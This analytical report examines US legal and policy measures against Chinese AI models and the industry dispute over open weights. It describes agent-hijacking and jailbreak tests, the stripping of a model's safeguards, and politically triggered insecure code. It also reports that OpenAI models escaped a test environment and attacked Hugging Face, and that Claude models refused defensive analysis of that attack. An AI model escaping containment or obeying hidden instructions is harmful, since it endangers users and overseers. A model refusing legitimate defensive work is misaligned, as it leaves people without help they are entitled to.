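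*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) compares this ban to the one Congress imposed on Huawei and ZTE in the defense act for fiscal 2019. The methods are similar, but the Huawei ban is much stricter on contractors. It generally stops agencies from contracting with a company that uses the banned equipment as an important part of any system, even in work unrelated to the government. Under a similar rule for AI, the software company would have to choose between using DeepSeek and contracting with the Army.

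Even the narrower ban takes some effort to follow. The law firm Freshfields warned contractors that they would need to look into the origins and ownership of the AI they use. The hardest part may be the ban on AI from any entity that High Flyer has "supported", a word the act does not define. A donation from High Flyer, a hedge fund, to a university laboratory might count, and a contractor could not easily find out about it. The section does not require contractors to certify that they comply, and it does not mention subcontractors.

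The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for scientific research, for testing and analysis, for counterterrorism and other military operations, or for critical functions. He must take whatever steps he thinks necessary to reduce the risk, but unlike agency heads under the No Adversarial AI Act, he does not have to tell Congress.

Section 6604 of the same act directs the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, according to the legislative tracker Legis1. Freshfields describes a matching restriction on companies that perform intelligence contracts.

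#### Rules for all models in the same act

The act also contains rules that apply to the Pentagon's AI regardless of where it comes from. Basumallik and colleagues describe two of them. Section 1533 orders a standard way to assess the performance and security of the Pentagon's AI models. Section 1513 orders security standards for AI systems, which contractors who develop or host AI for the Pentagon will have to meet.

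These rules will take much longer to have any effect. The Pentagon had 30 days to remove DeepSeek, but it has until June 2027 to finish the assessment method and until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. The difference is partly unavoidable, since officials can ban a company by name without testing anything. Basumallik and colleagues worry that the assessments will fall behind because developers release many new models each year.

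In this case, Congress adopted an origin-based ban alongside assessment rules for all models. This is only modest evidence that such bans don't replace general rules, because the assessment rules govern what the Pentagon uses, and an American frontier developer that does not sell to the Pentagon can ignore them.

### The definitions compared

The table sets out the two bills and the two parts of section 1532.

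| Measure | Status | Named company | Country test | Derivative models | Duties on contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | Bill | DeepSeek's app; successors from High Flyer or companies it owns | None | Not mentioned | Remove the app from equipment that a federal contract requires them to use |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Bill | None | Four countries; location, 20 percent ownership, or control | Not mentioned | None directly, but agencies could exclude them or their suppliers |
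| Section 1532, mandatory part | Law | DeepSeek, High Flyer and entities High Flyer owns, funds or supports | None | "Successor" AI from the same developers; other companies' derivatives not mentioned | Do not use the AI in performing a Pentagon contract |
| Section 1532, optional part | Law, but a ban requires the Secretary's guidance | None | Domicile in four countries, or their unmitigated influence; also companies on US government lists | Not mentioned | The same, once the Secretary issues guidance |

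The two country tests would give different results for the Texas startup with three investors from Shenzhen. Under the No Adversarial AI Act, the investors' combined 21 percent stake would be enough for the ban to cover the company. Under section 1532, the Secretary would have to find that the Chinese government had influence over the company and that the company had not dealt with that influence, for example by keeping foreign investors away from sensitive decisions. The bill's test is easier to apply, but it would cover more companies that pose no real danger.

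The defense act is broader in one respect, because the Consolidated Screening List includes companies from many countries. An AI company in Dubai that the Commerce Department had put on the Entity List would be a covered company, even if it had no connection to China.

None of the four definitions addresses Chinese models that someone else has modified. The word "successor" in section 1532 most naturally means DeepSeek's own later models. Applying it to an American company's fine-tuned version of R1 would be a stretch, although the Pentagon could argue that the original weights inside that version are still AI that DeepSeek developed. The ban does apply to models that DeepSeek made from Meta's Llama, because DeepSeek developed them.

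Whether the federal definitions are too wide or too narrow depends on their purpose. If the aim is to keep government data away from China, banning DeepSeek's weights from a secure Pentagon server is hard to justify. If the aim is to avoid hidden behaviour in Chinese models, it makes little sense to ban DeepSeek and leave Qwen to the Secretary's discretion. DeepSeek was singled out because it was the Chinese developer that members of Congress had heard of in early 2025.

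### The defense bills for fiscal 2027

The House Armed Services Committee approved its defense bill for fiscal 2027 by 44 votes to 12 on June 4, 2026, MeriTalk reported. According to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), section 1522 would allow the Pentagon to ban certain AI platforms and remove them from its systems. It does not appear to require the Pentagon to do either. Its effect will depend on the definition of a banned platform. If the definition is based on the developer's country, section 1522 would mostly build on the existing ban, but if it is based on risk, the Pentagon could use the section against an American vendor.

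The committee was firmer about robots. According to its heading, Section 163 of Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would prohibit the Pentagon from buying or using humanoid robots that foreign adversaries produce, develop or control.

Field lists no Senate counterpart to section 1522. The Senate committee concentrated on suppliers and their links to China. Section 811 of its bill would gather the existing restrictions on buying from certain countries in one place in federal law, which could help contractors who now track many separate bans. Section 883 would require companies entering certain Pentagon contracts to report their operations related to China. Other sections of Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would ban Chinese-made optical fiber, and also televisions, modems and routers involving Chinese-controlled companies. The committee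 evidently had no objection to country-based bans, so the lack of a wider ban on AI models may only mean that nobody pushed hard for one.

Both bills again also include rules that apply to the Pentagon's AI regardless of its country of origin. The House bill would create a program for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities, while the Senate committee's bill would require competition when the Pentagon buys AI models.

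None of this is law yet. By mid-October the House had passed its bill, but the Senate version had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers must still pass the same text before the president can sign it. The final bill was still pending on November 17, when Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged members to leave out provisions that would harm the AI chip industry. Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, was concerned with limits on American chip exports. Those limits have attracted far more lobbying than the question of which chatbots the Pentagon may use, probably because American companies have much more money at stake.

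## The case for restricting models because they are Chinese

Supporters of wider restrictions think that Chinese models endanger private companies as well as government systems. The fullest statement of their case is *Beijing's AI Playbook*, the joint House report of November 20, 2026, by two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Over seven months they received classified briefings and collected documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor.

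The argument has changed since DeepSeek released R1. In April 2025, the Select Committee's main complaint was that DeepSeek's website and app were a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", as CyberScoop reported. The chairmen now accept that this complaint barely applies to a company that runs the weights on American servers. In 2026, they rely more on concerns about hidden behaviour, commercial dependence and the copying of American models.

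### The Huawei comparison

The chairmen compare Chinese AI to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen describe DJI as a similar case, because its cheap drones became common among police departments, farmers and power companies before the government restricted new foreign models in December 2025.

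A foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee argues that Washington should act before companies come to rely on Chinese AI. It says a Chinese model would be even harder to remove than a Chinese radio on a cell tower, because anyone can copy the model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Its best example is Anysphere's Composer 2. The public learned that Composer 2 was based on a Moonshot model only after an independent developer worked it out.

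The comparison works well for how the technology spreads, but less well for what happens afterwards. A telecom supplier usually keeps servicing and updating its equipment, while the developer of a downloaded model has no access to the copy. A downloaded model may also be easier to remove. DoorDash's six-month estimate covered only one model, and the company told the committees that it could switch away from most of its other Chinese models almost immediately. But DoorDash has engineers whose job is to compare models, while a hospital that bought scheduling software with Qwen inside might not know it had a Chinese model to replace.

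### Five findings and twelve recommendations

The report has five main findings. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's blog summary of the report, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of this use is hard to track. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from the leading open-model site over the preceding year.
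2. Companies choose these models for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative. The best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones.
3. Much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models. American firms also reportedly earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese laboratories.
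4. Beijing deliberately uses open weights, subsidies and low prices to make other countries dependent, and Chinese developers have begun to seek payment from large users.
5. The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and ordinary evaluations may miss some of their behaviour.

The evidence for wide use is better than the evidence for dependence. Downloads are a crude measure, since one company can download a model many times and another can download it and never use it. DoorDash reported more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families, but it counted any family that had cost at least $5,000 to run, so the total could be as low as $125,000, very little for a company of its size. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI work runs "overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models". The chairmen themselves call the three companies illustrative.

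A July tender for a People's Liberation Army cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and another military project called for models from four Chinese developers to run on a network with no internet connection, according to IANS. These records show that the Chinese military finds the models useful. They are weaker evidence that the developers work for the military, because any organization can download open weights without the developer's involvement.

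The twelve recommendations fall under five headings: building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing threat information and strengthening defences, penalising illicit copying, and setting durable rules with allies. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several. The government would support American open-weight models, evaluate Chinese ones systematically and set a standard for recording where a model comes from. Sellers would provide an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

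The chairmen would also bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver process. This would extend the Pentagon's DeepSeek ban to other agencies and other Chinese developers. The widest restriction on private business that Smalley and IANS mention would bar Chinese models from high-risk functions of critical infrastructure. For example, a power company might have to stop using Qwen to control its grid, but Airbnb could keep its customer service agent.

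### Why origin might matter even if a model passes its tests

Supporters of origin-based rules give two main reasons why the government shouldn't just test every model and restrict the dangerous ones.

The first argument is that tests cannot establish what a developer intended. Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, so Beijing could in principle order a developer to train a model to misbehave in rare circumstances. An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger would probably never see the misbehavior. On this view, knowing who trained a model gives information that test scores don't.

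The chairmen cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive topic. They worry about hidden differences like this because a programmer testing a coding tool would have no reason to vary the politics of a request. The research does not show sabotage, and CrowdStrike, a security company that reported this pattern in DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, thought it was more likely an unintended result of political training. The effect on the user's software could be the same whether or not it was intended.

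The second answer is that wide adoption creates dependence. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that it gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Even if Qwen were perfectly safe, Beijing could threaten to withhold the next version once thousands of American companies had built their products around it. No safety test would detect that risk. The chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of "low-cost technology exports" combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

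This argument depends on how hard it is for companies to stop using Chinese models. If most can switch as easily as DoorDash says it can, the threat would be weak. If they fine-tune the models on their own data and build other software around them, as Airbnb has started to do, the threat would be stronger.

### Government tests of DeepSeek and later models

The best-known evidence that Chinese models are less secure comes from CAISI, which in September 2025 compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The comparison used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI built with universities and other agencies.

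One set of tests covered agent hijacking. An AI agent acts on a user's behalf, for example by reading emails and running programs. In a hijacking attack, someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page. CAISI ran these attacks in a simulated environment. NIST reported that agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed the malicious instructions 12 times as often on average as agents based on American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials.

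CAISI also tested jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model complies when it would normally refuse. With one common technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models.

These differences are large, but each figure has limits. The hijacking result is a ratio, and twelvefold could mean 1 percent against 12 percent or 5 percent against 60 percent, which would be very different risks for a business. The jailbreaking result covers a single technique, and a model that resists one technique may fail against another. Both results are for models from 2025, which DeepSeek has since replaced.

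More importantly, tests of one company's models are weak evidence about Chinese models in general. When CAISI later assessed Zhipu's GLM-5.2, publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against it, and CAISI judged it probably more robust to hijacking than other open-weight models. A skilled attacker could still invent a new attack. But if one Chinese developer can largely fix this weakness, the weakness is a poor reason to restrict all of them.

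GLM-5.2 did worse on safeguards against misuse. According to NIST's summary of the assessment, it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American reference models and would help develop cyber exploits.

Political bias is more closely tied to a model's origin, because China's content rules apply to all its developers. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. It later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages. According to NIST, the model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points in one comparison. This bias matters a great deal for a school that uses a model to teach history, but less for a company that uses one to sort delivery complaints.

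#### Cyber capability

After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, the American and British testing institutes examined its ability to carry out cyberattacks and published their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. K3 never managed to run an attacker's own code on the target, which was the most serious outcome, while the most capable American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

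The institutes also tested K3 on the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

The simulated network had no active defenders and deliberately included a path for the attacker, so one success in ten does not mean that K3 could break into a well-run bank. The institutes called their results preliminary, and their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability came from a single benchmark. They had also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure those models' maximum capability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The test therefore compares the models' capabilities well,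 but not the two countries' safeguards.

The chairmen note that NIST has since identified a newer Zhipu model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time. They also report that stripping its safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. The UK institute has warned that open models with growing cyber skills create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

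These findings are a good reason to worry about releasing the weights of capable models, but a weaker reason to stop American companies from using those models. The chairmen describe breaches at several South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A ban on DeepSeek in Korean offices would not have stopped the attacker. Likewise, barring DoorDash from using Kimi would not stop a criminal from downloading it to attack an American bank.

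### The distillation advisory

The third part of the case is that Chinese developers built their models by copying American ones. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun of doing this on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes distillation as a generally legitimate research technique. The agencies object to how these companies allegedly obtained American models' outputs and how much they took.

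According to the agencies, the companies extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. American developers block users in China, so the companies bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations". They shared premium subscriptions among teams and spread their requests across many providers to avoid detection. MiniMax allegedly tried to convince Anthropic's Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

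Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had made a similar accusation in July. The agencies conclude that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

If this is right, Chinese models are cheap partly because their makers avoided costs that American companies had to pay. Mahmood (2026), testifying to the Select Committee on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, argued that China's shortages of capital, talent and chips increasingly force it to compete by illegitimate means. When the chairmen opened their inquiry, they also warned that Chinese companies were repackaging American capabilities without the original safeguards (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint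 Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026).

The advisory is useful as a statement of what three agencies believe, but outsiders can check little of it because it describes methods and lists models without showing the account records or traffic behind the claims. It also says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used a dozen American models to train R1 and V3, but two of the listed models were released later, GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. Most of the others also came out after the original R1.

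The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and got the dates wrong. A dating error would not make the whole accusation false, and American developers have published similar complaints. But it is a surprising mistake in a document that relies on evidence readers cannot see, and it makes the claim that distillation was the "core" of DeepSeek's success harder to accept.

"Awareness" is also a modest claim, since it does not mean that Beijing ordered the copying or helped with it. Even if every detail is correct, the complaint is about how six companies behaved, so it would justify penalties for those companies more easily than a rule against every Chinese model, including those trained without the outputs of American models.

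### From Hawley's bill to the disclosure plan

Calls to restrict Chinese models beyond government use began within days of R1's release. On January 29, 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology and intellectual property developed in China. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Downloading weights from a Chinese server could plausibly count as importing them, so the bill might have made it a crime for a student to try DeepSeek on a laptop. The bill, which Congress did not pass, would also have stopped American companies from doing AI research with Chinese partners.

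OpenAI suggested a narrower approach in its March 2025 submission to the White House on a national AI plan, in which the United States and its closest allies would ban Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create security risks. It called DeepSeek state-subsidised and state-controlled, compared it to Huawei, and warned that Beijing could compel the company to manipulate its models to cause harm. OpenAI competes with DeepSeek and had an obvious interest in such a ban, which is a reason to check its argument carefully, though the argument could still be right.

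The administration considered several measures over the following year. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarises an Axios report of July 20, 2026, published days after Kimi K3 came out. Officials had discussed:

- adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List;
- having the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office warn businesses about Chinese models;
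- an executive order to make American hosts guarantee the security of Chinese models and accept liability if someone compromised them;
- Commerce Department rules to restrict Chinese open models under its supply-chain powers.

None of these went ahead, because officials who worried about innovation objected. By July some of those officials had left, and those who remained reportedly favoured gradual discouragement over a formal ban. One source called the approach "slower and more durable". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who worked on the administration's AI plan, predicted in a post that agencies would issue warnings instead of a ban.

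Ball's prediction has held up fairly well. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), the government had added no Chinese developer to the Entity List over distillation as of October. The September advisory was a warning, but its three immediate recommendations were for American AI companies that wanted to stop the copying, and it was not mainly advice to businesses like Airbnb about which models to use.

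One reason for caution is that Beijing can retaliate. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry rejected the distillation allegations on July 27 and threatened countermeasures. President Trump was also trying to improve relations. He met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November and spoke warmly about China, just before the House chairmen published their report.

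The disclosure plan that Reuters revealed that week fits this approach. Reuters called it a "name and shame" campaign in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Moolenaar welcomed the plan, noting that risks remain even when an American company runs a model itself.

A notice on Airbnb's website would tell guests that Qwen might be answering them, but it would not make Qwen more secure. The plan would also work only for companies that know which models they are using. The AI bill of materials would help companies find out, so the two proposals make more sense together.

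### What an Entity List entry would do

An Entity List entry restricts what people can send to a developer, such as advanced chips or controlled software. It does not forbid Americans to download the developer's weights from a US site or to use them. Americans still download and run models from Zhipu, which is on the list. This suggests that ChinaTechNews is wrong to write that a listing would effectively block American access to a laboratory's technology without a licence.

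Some contact with a listed developer could still require an export licence. If an engineer pasted unpublished jet engine designs into a prompt to Zhipu's hosted model, that could count as an export of technology to Zhipu. Privately sending the company an unpublished technical fix could also require a licence, but posting the same fix publicly usually would not, because the export rules generally exclude published technology.

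A listing is mainly meant to slow a developer down by cutting it off from American suppliers. It has not obviously worked on Zhipu. About a year and a half after being listed, Zhipu released GLM-5.2, which CAISI thought was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at the time. Zhipu might have done even better without the listing. A listing could also scare off American companies whose lawyers prefer to avoid any association with the list, even when the law allows it.

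### What Commerce's transaction powers would do

Commerce's power over foreign technology transactions is much better suited to stopping Americans from using a model. It comes from an executive order that President Trump signed in 2019. Commerce can prohibit the acquisition, import, transfer, installation or use of information technology designed, developed, manufactured or supplied by a company that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, if the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk to the United States or its people.

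DeepSeek and Moonshot would easily meet the first condition because both are under Chinese jurisdiction. Commerce would not have to prove that Beijing directs them. The power covers acquisition and use as well as sales, so it would not matter that the weights are free. Commerce would still have to justify its finding of risk, and it could draw on CAISI's tests or the distillation advisory to do so.

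Commerce would then have to decide who the restrictions would cover. It could order Hugging Face to stop offering Kimi's weights and cloud companies to stop hosting them, but let people who had already downloaded the model keep using it. New users would need to find a copy elsewhere, probably on a foreign site. Commerce took a similar approach to Kaspersky in 2024, when it banned new sales and, later, software updates but did not penalise people who kept using the product.

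A stricter order could also ban use. Airbnb would then have to remove Qwen by a deadline or risk penalties, even though it had never paid Alibaba. Commerce could enforce the ban against large companies, which have auditors and something to lose, but it would have much more trouble finding a programmer who ran Kimi at home.

Restricting models under the 2019 order also faces a legal obstacle, because the order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which does not let the president restrict imports of "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok in 2020. A host could argue that published weights are informational materials, since they are numbers that anyone can read and copy. Commerce would reply that weights function as software, and it is hard to predict which side would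 win. Congress could avoid the question by passing a new law, as it eventually did with TikTok.

### Why supporters expect American developers to benefit

Supporters generally think an origin-based rule would leave American developers alone, because it applies only to models from foreign adversaries. OpenAI and Anthropic would not have to test or change anything, and they might gain customers. The Edge Singapore points out that nearly free Chinese models take away revenue that American companies need to pay for data centres and staff. If Airbnb had to give up Qwen, some of its spending would go to an American developer.

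Supporters also think that penalties for distillation would protect American research. A laboratory has less reason to spend heavily on a new model if a competitor can copy much of it within months and give the result away. Banning the finished model in the United States would protect research less than stopping the copying would, since the Chinese developer could still release the model everywhere else.

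The chairmen asked President Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to direct agencies to use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Government customers would provide income and might reassure private buyers. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

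It is less clear how much switching would cost. In 2025 CAISI found that one American model could match DeepSeek's best model at 35 percent lower cost on average, which suggests that companies could save money by switching. By November 2026 the chairmen had concluded that no American open-weight model offered what businesses wanted at a competitive price. In their July letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they had already acknowledged lower costs and greater customization as reasons to choose Chinese models.

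Timing therefore matters a lot. If good American alternatives already exist when restrictions take effect, companies can switch cheaply and American developers will gain most of the business. If not, some companies will pay more or use worse models until those alternatives appear, and critics will have a stronger argument that the policy is protectionist. Anysphere, an American developer whose flagship model depends on Kimi, would be in an especially awkward position.

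## The case that such restrictions harm American AI

Critics of wider restrictions think American companies would suffer most of the harm. On July 24, 2026, amid reports that the White House might ban Chinese models, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against prohibiting open weights. The signatories argued that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced AI without training a model from scratch, and keep customers from being tied to one supplier. They admitted that developers lose control of their weights on release, but said defenders against cyberattacks need models comparable to the attackers'. A later copy of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 250 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and DoorDash but not Anthropic.

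The signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" but never mention China, so a company could agree with them while favouring sanctions on Moonshot. Other critics were more direct. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said American companies should not be afraid to use "excellent" Chinese models, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026). The startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies wrote on July 22 that losing models available abroad would raise American startups' costs while their foreign competitors kept access. JP Schnapper-Casteras quotes their letter in a commentary for the Atlantic Council.

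These critics make several different arguments, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### What American companies would lose

Chinese models are popular with developers. The three most used models on OpenRouter in October 2026 were all Chinese, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many companies' models, measures use in tokens. Its figures exclude models that companies run on their own machines and access they buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

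Y Combinator's letter cited a survey of founders in its network, nearly half of whom said they used open-weight models in their products. That figure includes American and European models, and startup founders are not typical of American business. The House chairmen's figure of 41 percent counts only downloads. Nobody seems to have measured the share of American companies' AI work done with Chinese models, which would be the most useful number.

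The savings vary just as much. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for general text on Arena, a site that ranks models, at roughly 40 percent lower cost. In the UK institute's simulated network attack, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost over 98 percent less to run than comparable closed models. But in 2025 CAISI found an American model that matched DeepSeek's best for less money. A company can't learn much from these figures without trying the models on its own work.

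Losing access would hurt some companies more than others. In *6 months to live for open models* (2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that a ban would demolish the young American industry that hosts and fine-tunes open models. He points out that these businesses rely on the models continuing to improve. Letting them keep the weights they had already downloaded would therefore help only for a while.

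The House chairmen, who warn about dependence on Chinese models, agree with Lambert that American companies need the next versions of those models. Lambert worries that Washington will cut off access, while the chairmen worry that Beijing will. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting exports of its best models. If it does, American companies could lose access without any US ban.

Restrictions would also hurt research. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, said that losing all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Researchers can examine the inner workings of an open-weight model in ways that closed developers do not allow. They could still do this with American open models, but those are weaker.

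The best example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked the company's systems. Hugging Face first asked Claude models to help investigate, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one, as Brookings recounts. The company then used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Uren, this took hours instead of the usual days, and no sensitive data left Hugging Face's own hardware.

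This shows that a ban could hinder cyber defence, but not that defenders specifically need Chinese models. An equally good American open model would have worked, and a closed one might have too if its developer had relaxed the safeguards for a trusted security team.

Brookings compares a ban to the steep US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less innovation at home. A ban on models may do even more harm than the tariffs, because a car is mostly a finished product, while companies use models to make other things. A ban could therefore also make American software more expensive to produce and harder to sell abroad.

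But Brookings is too dismissive of the case for restrictions. In an August 2026 commentary, it said that calls for restrictions cite security threats with "little to no supporting evidence", although CAISI had published its tests of DeepSeek almost a year earlier. Those tests are evidence of a security threat, though they may not justify a ban on every Chinese model.

### Whether a ban would protect closed developers

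In July, David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), he called them a duopoly in AI model revenue, apparently meaning OpenAI and Anthropic, though he did not name them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees about the effect but disputes the closed developers' motive. In a statement Anthropic published on July 27, he wrote that stopping American businesses from using these models would protect US AI companies from competition, but "that has never been my goal".

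Lambert thinks Anthropic's campaign against distillation is regulatory capture, an attempt to use government rules to gain an advantage over competitors. He says the company has published little technical evidence for its accusations and recommends policies that would help its own business. He also argues that if its models are so dangerous, it should be able to stop Chinese companies from misusing them. That last point is unfair, because a company can fail to catch every fraudulent account and still have good reason to complain about fraud.

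The critics have interests of their own. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) notes that Replit, a coding platform that signed the letter, builds its product on other companies' models and wants them to be cheaper. Schnapper-Casteras is a partner at a venture capital firm that invests in AI. *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (Axios, 2026) suggests that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights.

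OpenAI and Google fit that pattern less well, because both sell closed models yet signed the letter. They had initially abstained, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Signing may not have hurt them much, since the letter left out China.

#### Public statements and private lobbying

Most information about private lobbying comes from unnamed people who spoke to Axios or The New York Times. The Times' account appears in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The table separates these reports from the companies' public statements and actions.

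| Company | Documented | Reported by unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". It did not sign the letter. | It pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. |
| OpenAI | In March 2025 it proposed banning Chinese models that violate privacy or create security risks. In July 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, said "having more models is a good thing", and it signed the letter. | It pushed for the same kind of restrictions as Anthropic. |
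| Google | It signed the letter. | Its executives worried that OpenAI and Anthropic would persuade the White House and secure their lead. |

The two columns conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic could oppose a ban on open weights and still ask for sanctions on Moonshot over distillation. Depending on their terms, those sanctions might stop American cloud companies from hosting Kimi. Lambert thinks Anthropic is in effect asking for a ban on nearly all Chinese open-weight models. Amodei answers that he wants to deter distillation and that a blanket ban is the wrong way to do it.

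OpenAI's position has been less clear. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios in July that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". The same week, Semafor quoted an OpenAI executive warning of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology. When journalists asked about a ban, Brockman spoke warmly about access but, as Forlini noted, never quite said he opposed a ban.

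The most damaging allegation is also the most weakly sourced. One unnamed person told Axios that leading AI labs "or their allies" approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. Axios did not identify the labs or the allies. The Times had stronger sourcing, with more than half a dozen current and former officials from government and industry, though some of them may have taken a side in the dispute.

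The evidence that a ban would help closed developers is strong, and OpenAI publicly asked for a limited one in 2025. There is no comparable public evidence that Anthropic sought a ban. Whether a ban is a good idea doesn't depend on the companies' motives, because one that prevented serious attacks might be worth having even if OpenAI profited from it.

### Warnings instead of rules

Some critics worry less about a ban than about lesser measures with a similar effect. An official warning or the threat of an Entity List entry could persuade a cautious company to drop Qwen. One of Axios's sources expected these measures to have a chilling effect on American companies that rely on Chinese models.

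The objection is partly about who makes the decision. Congress has to vote for a statute, and a court can strike down a regulation if the agency did not justify it properly. A government warning usually faces neither check, because it does not legally require anyone to act. If a hospital's lawyers read one and told the IT department to remove Qwen, the hospital would have no order to appeal. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) describes the wider fight as less about what AI can do than about who may build, copy and distribute it, and who decides when that becomes a security threat.

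There is some evidence that companies could become too cautious. For example, WilmerHale's overly broad reading of the fiscal 2026 defense act could lead Pentagon contractors to give up models that are still legal.

However, the pressure has not obviously driven users away. Chinese models led OpenRouter's rankings in October, a month after three security agencies accused their makers of copying American models. DoorDash signed the letter defending open weights in the same month that two House committees questioned the company about its use of Chinese AI. But OpenRouter's customers may be less cautious than banks or hospitals, so its figures could miss much of the effect.

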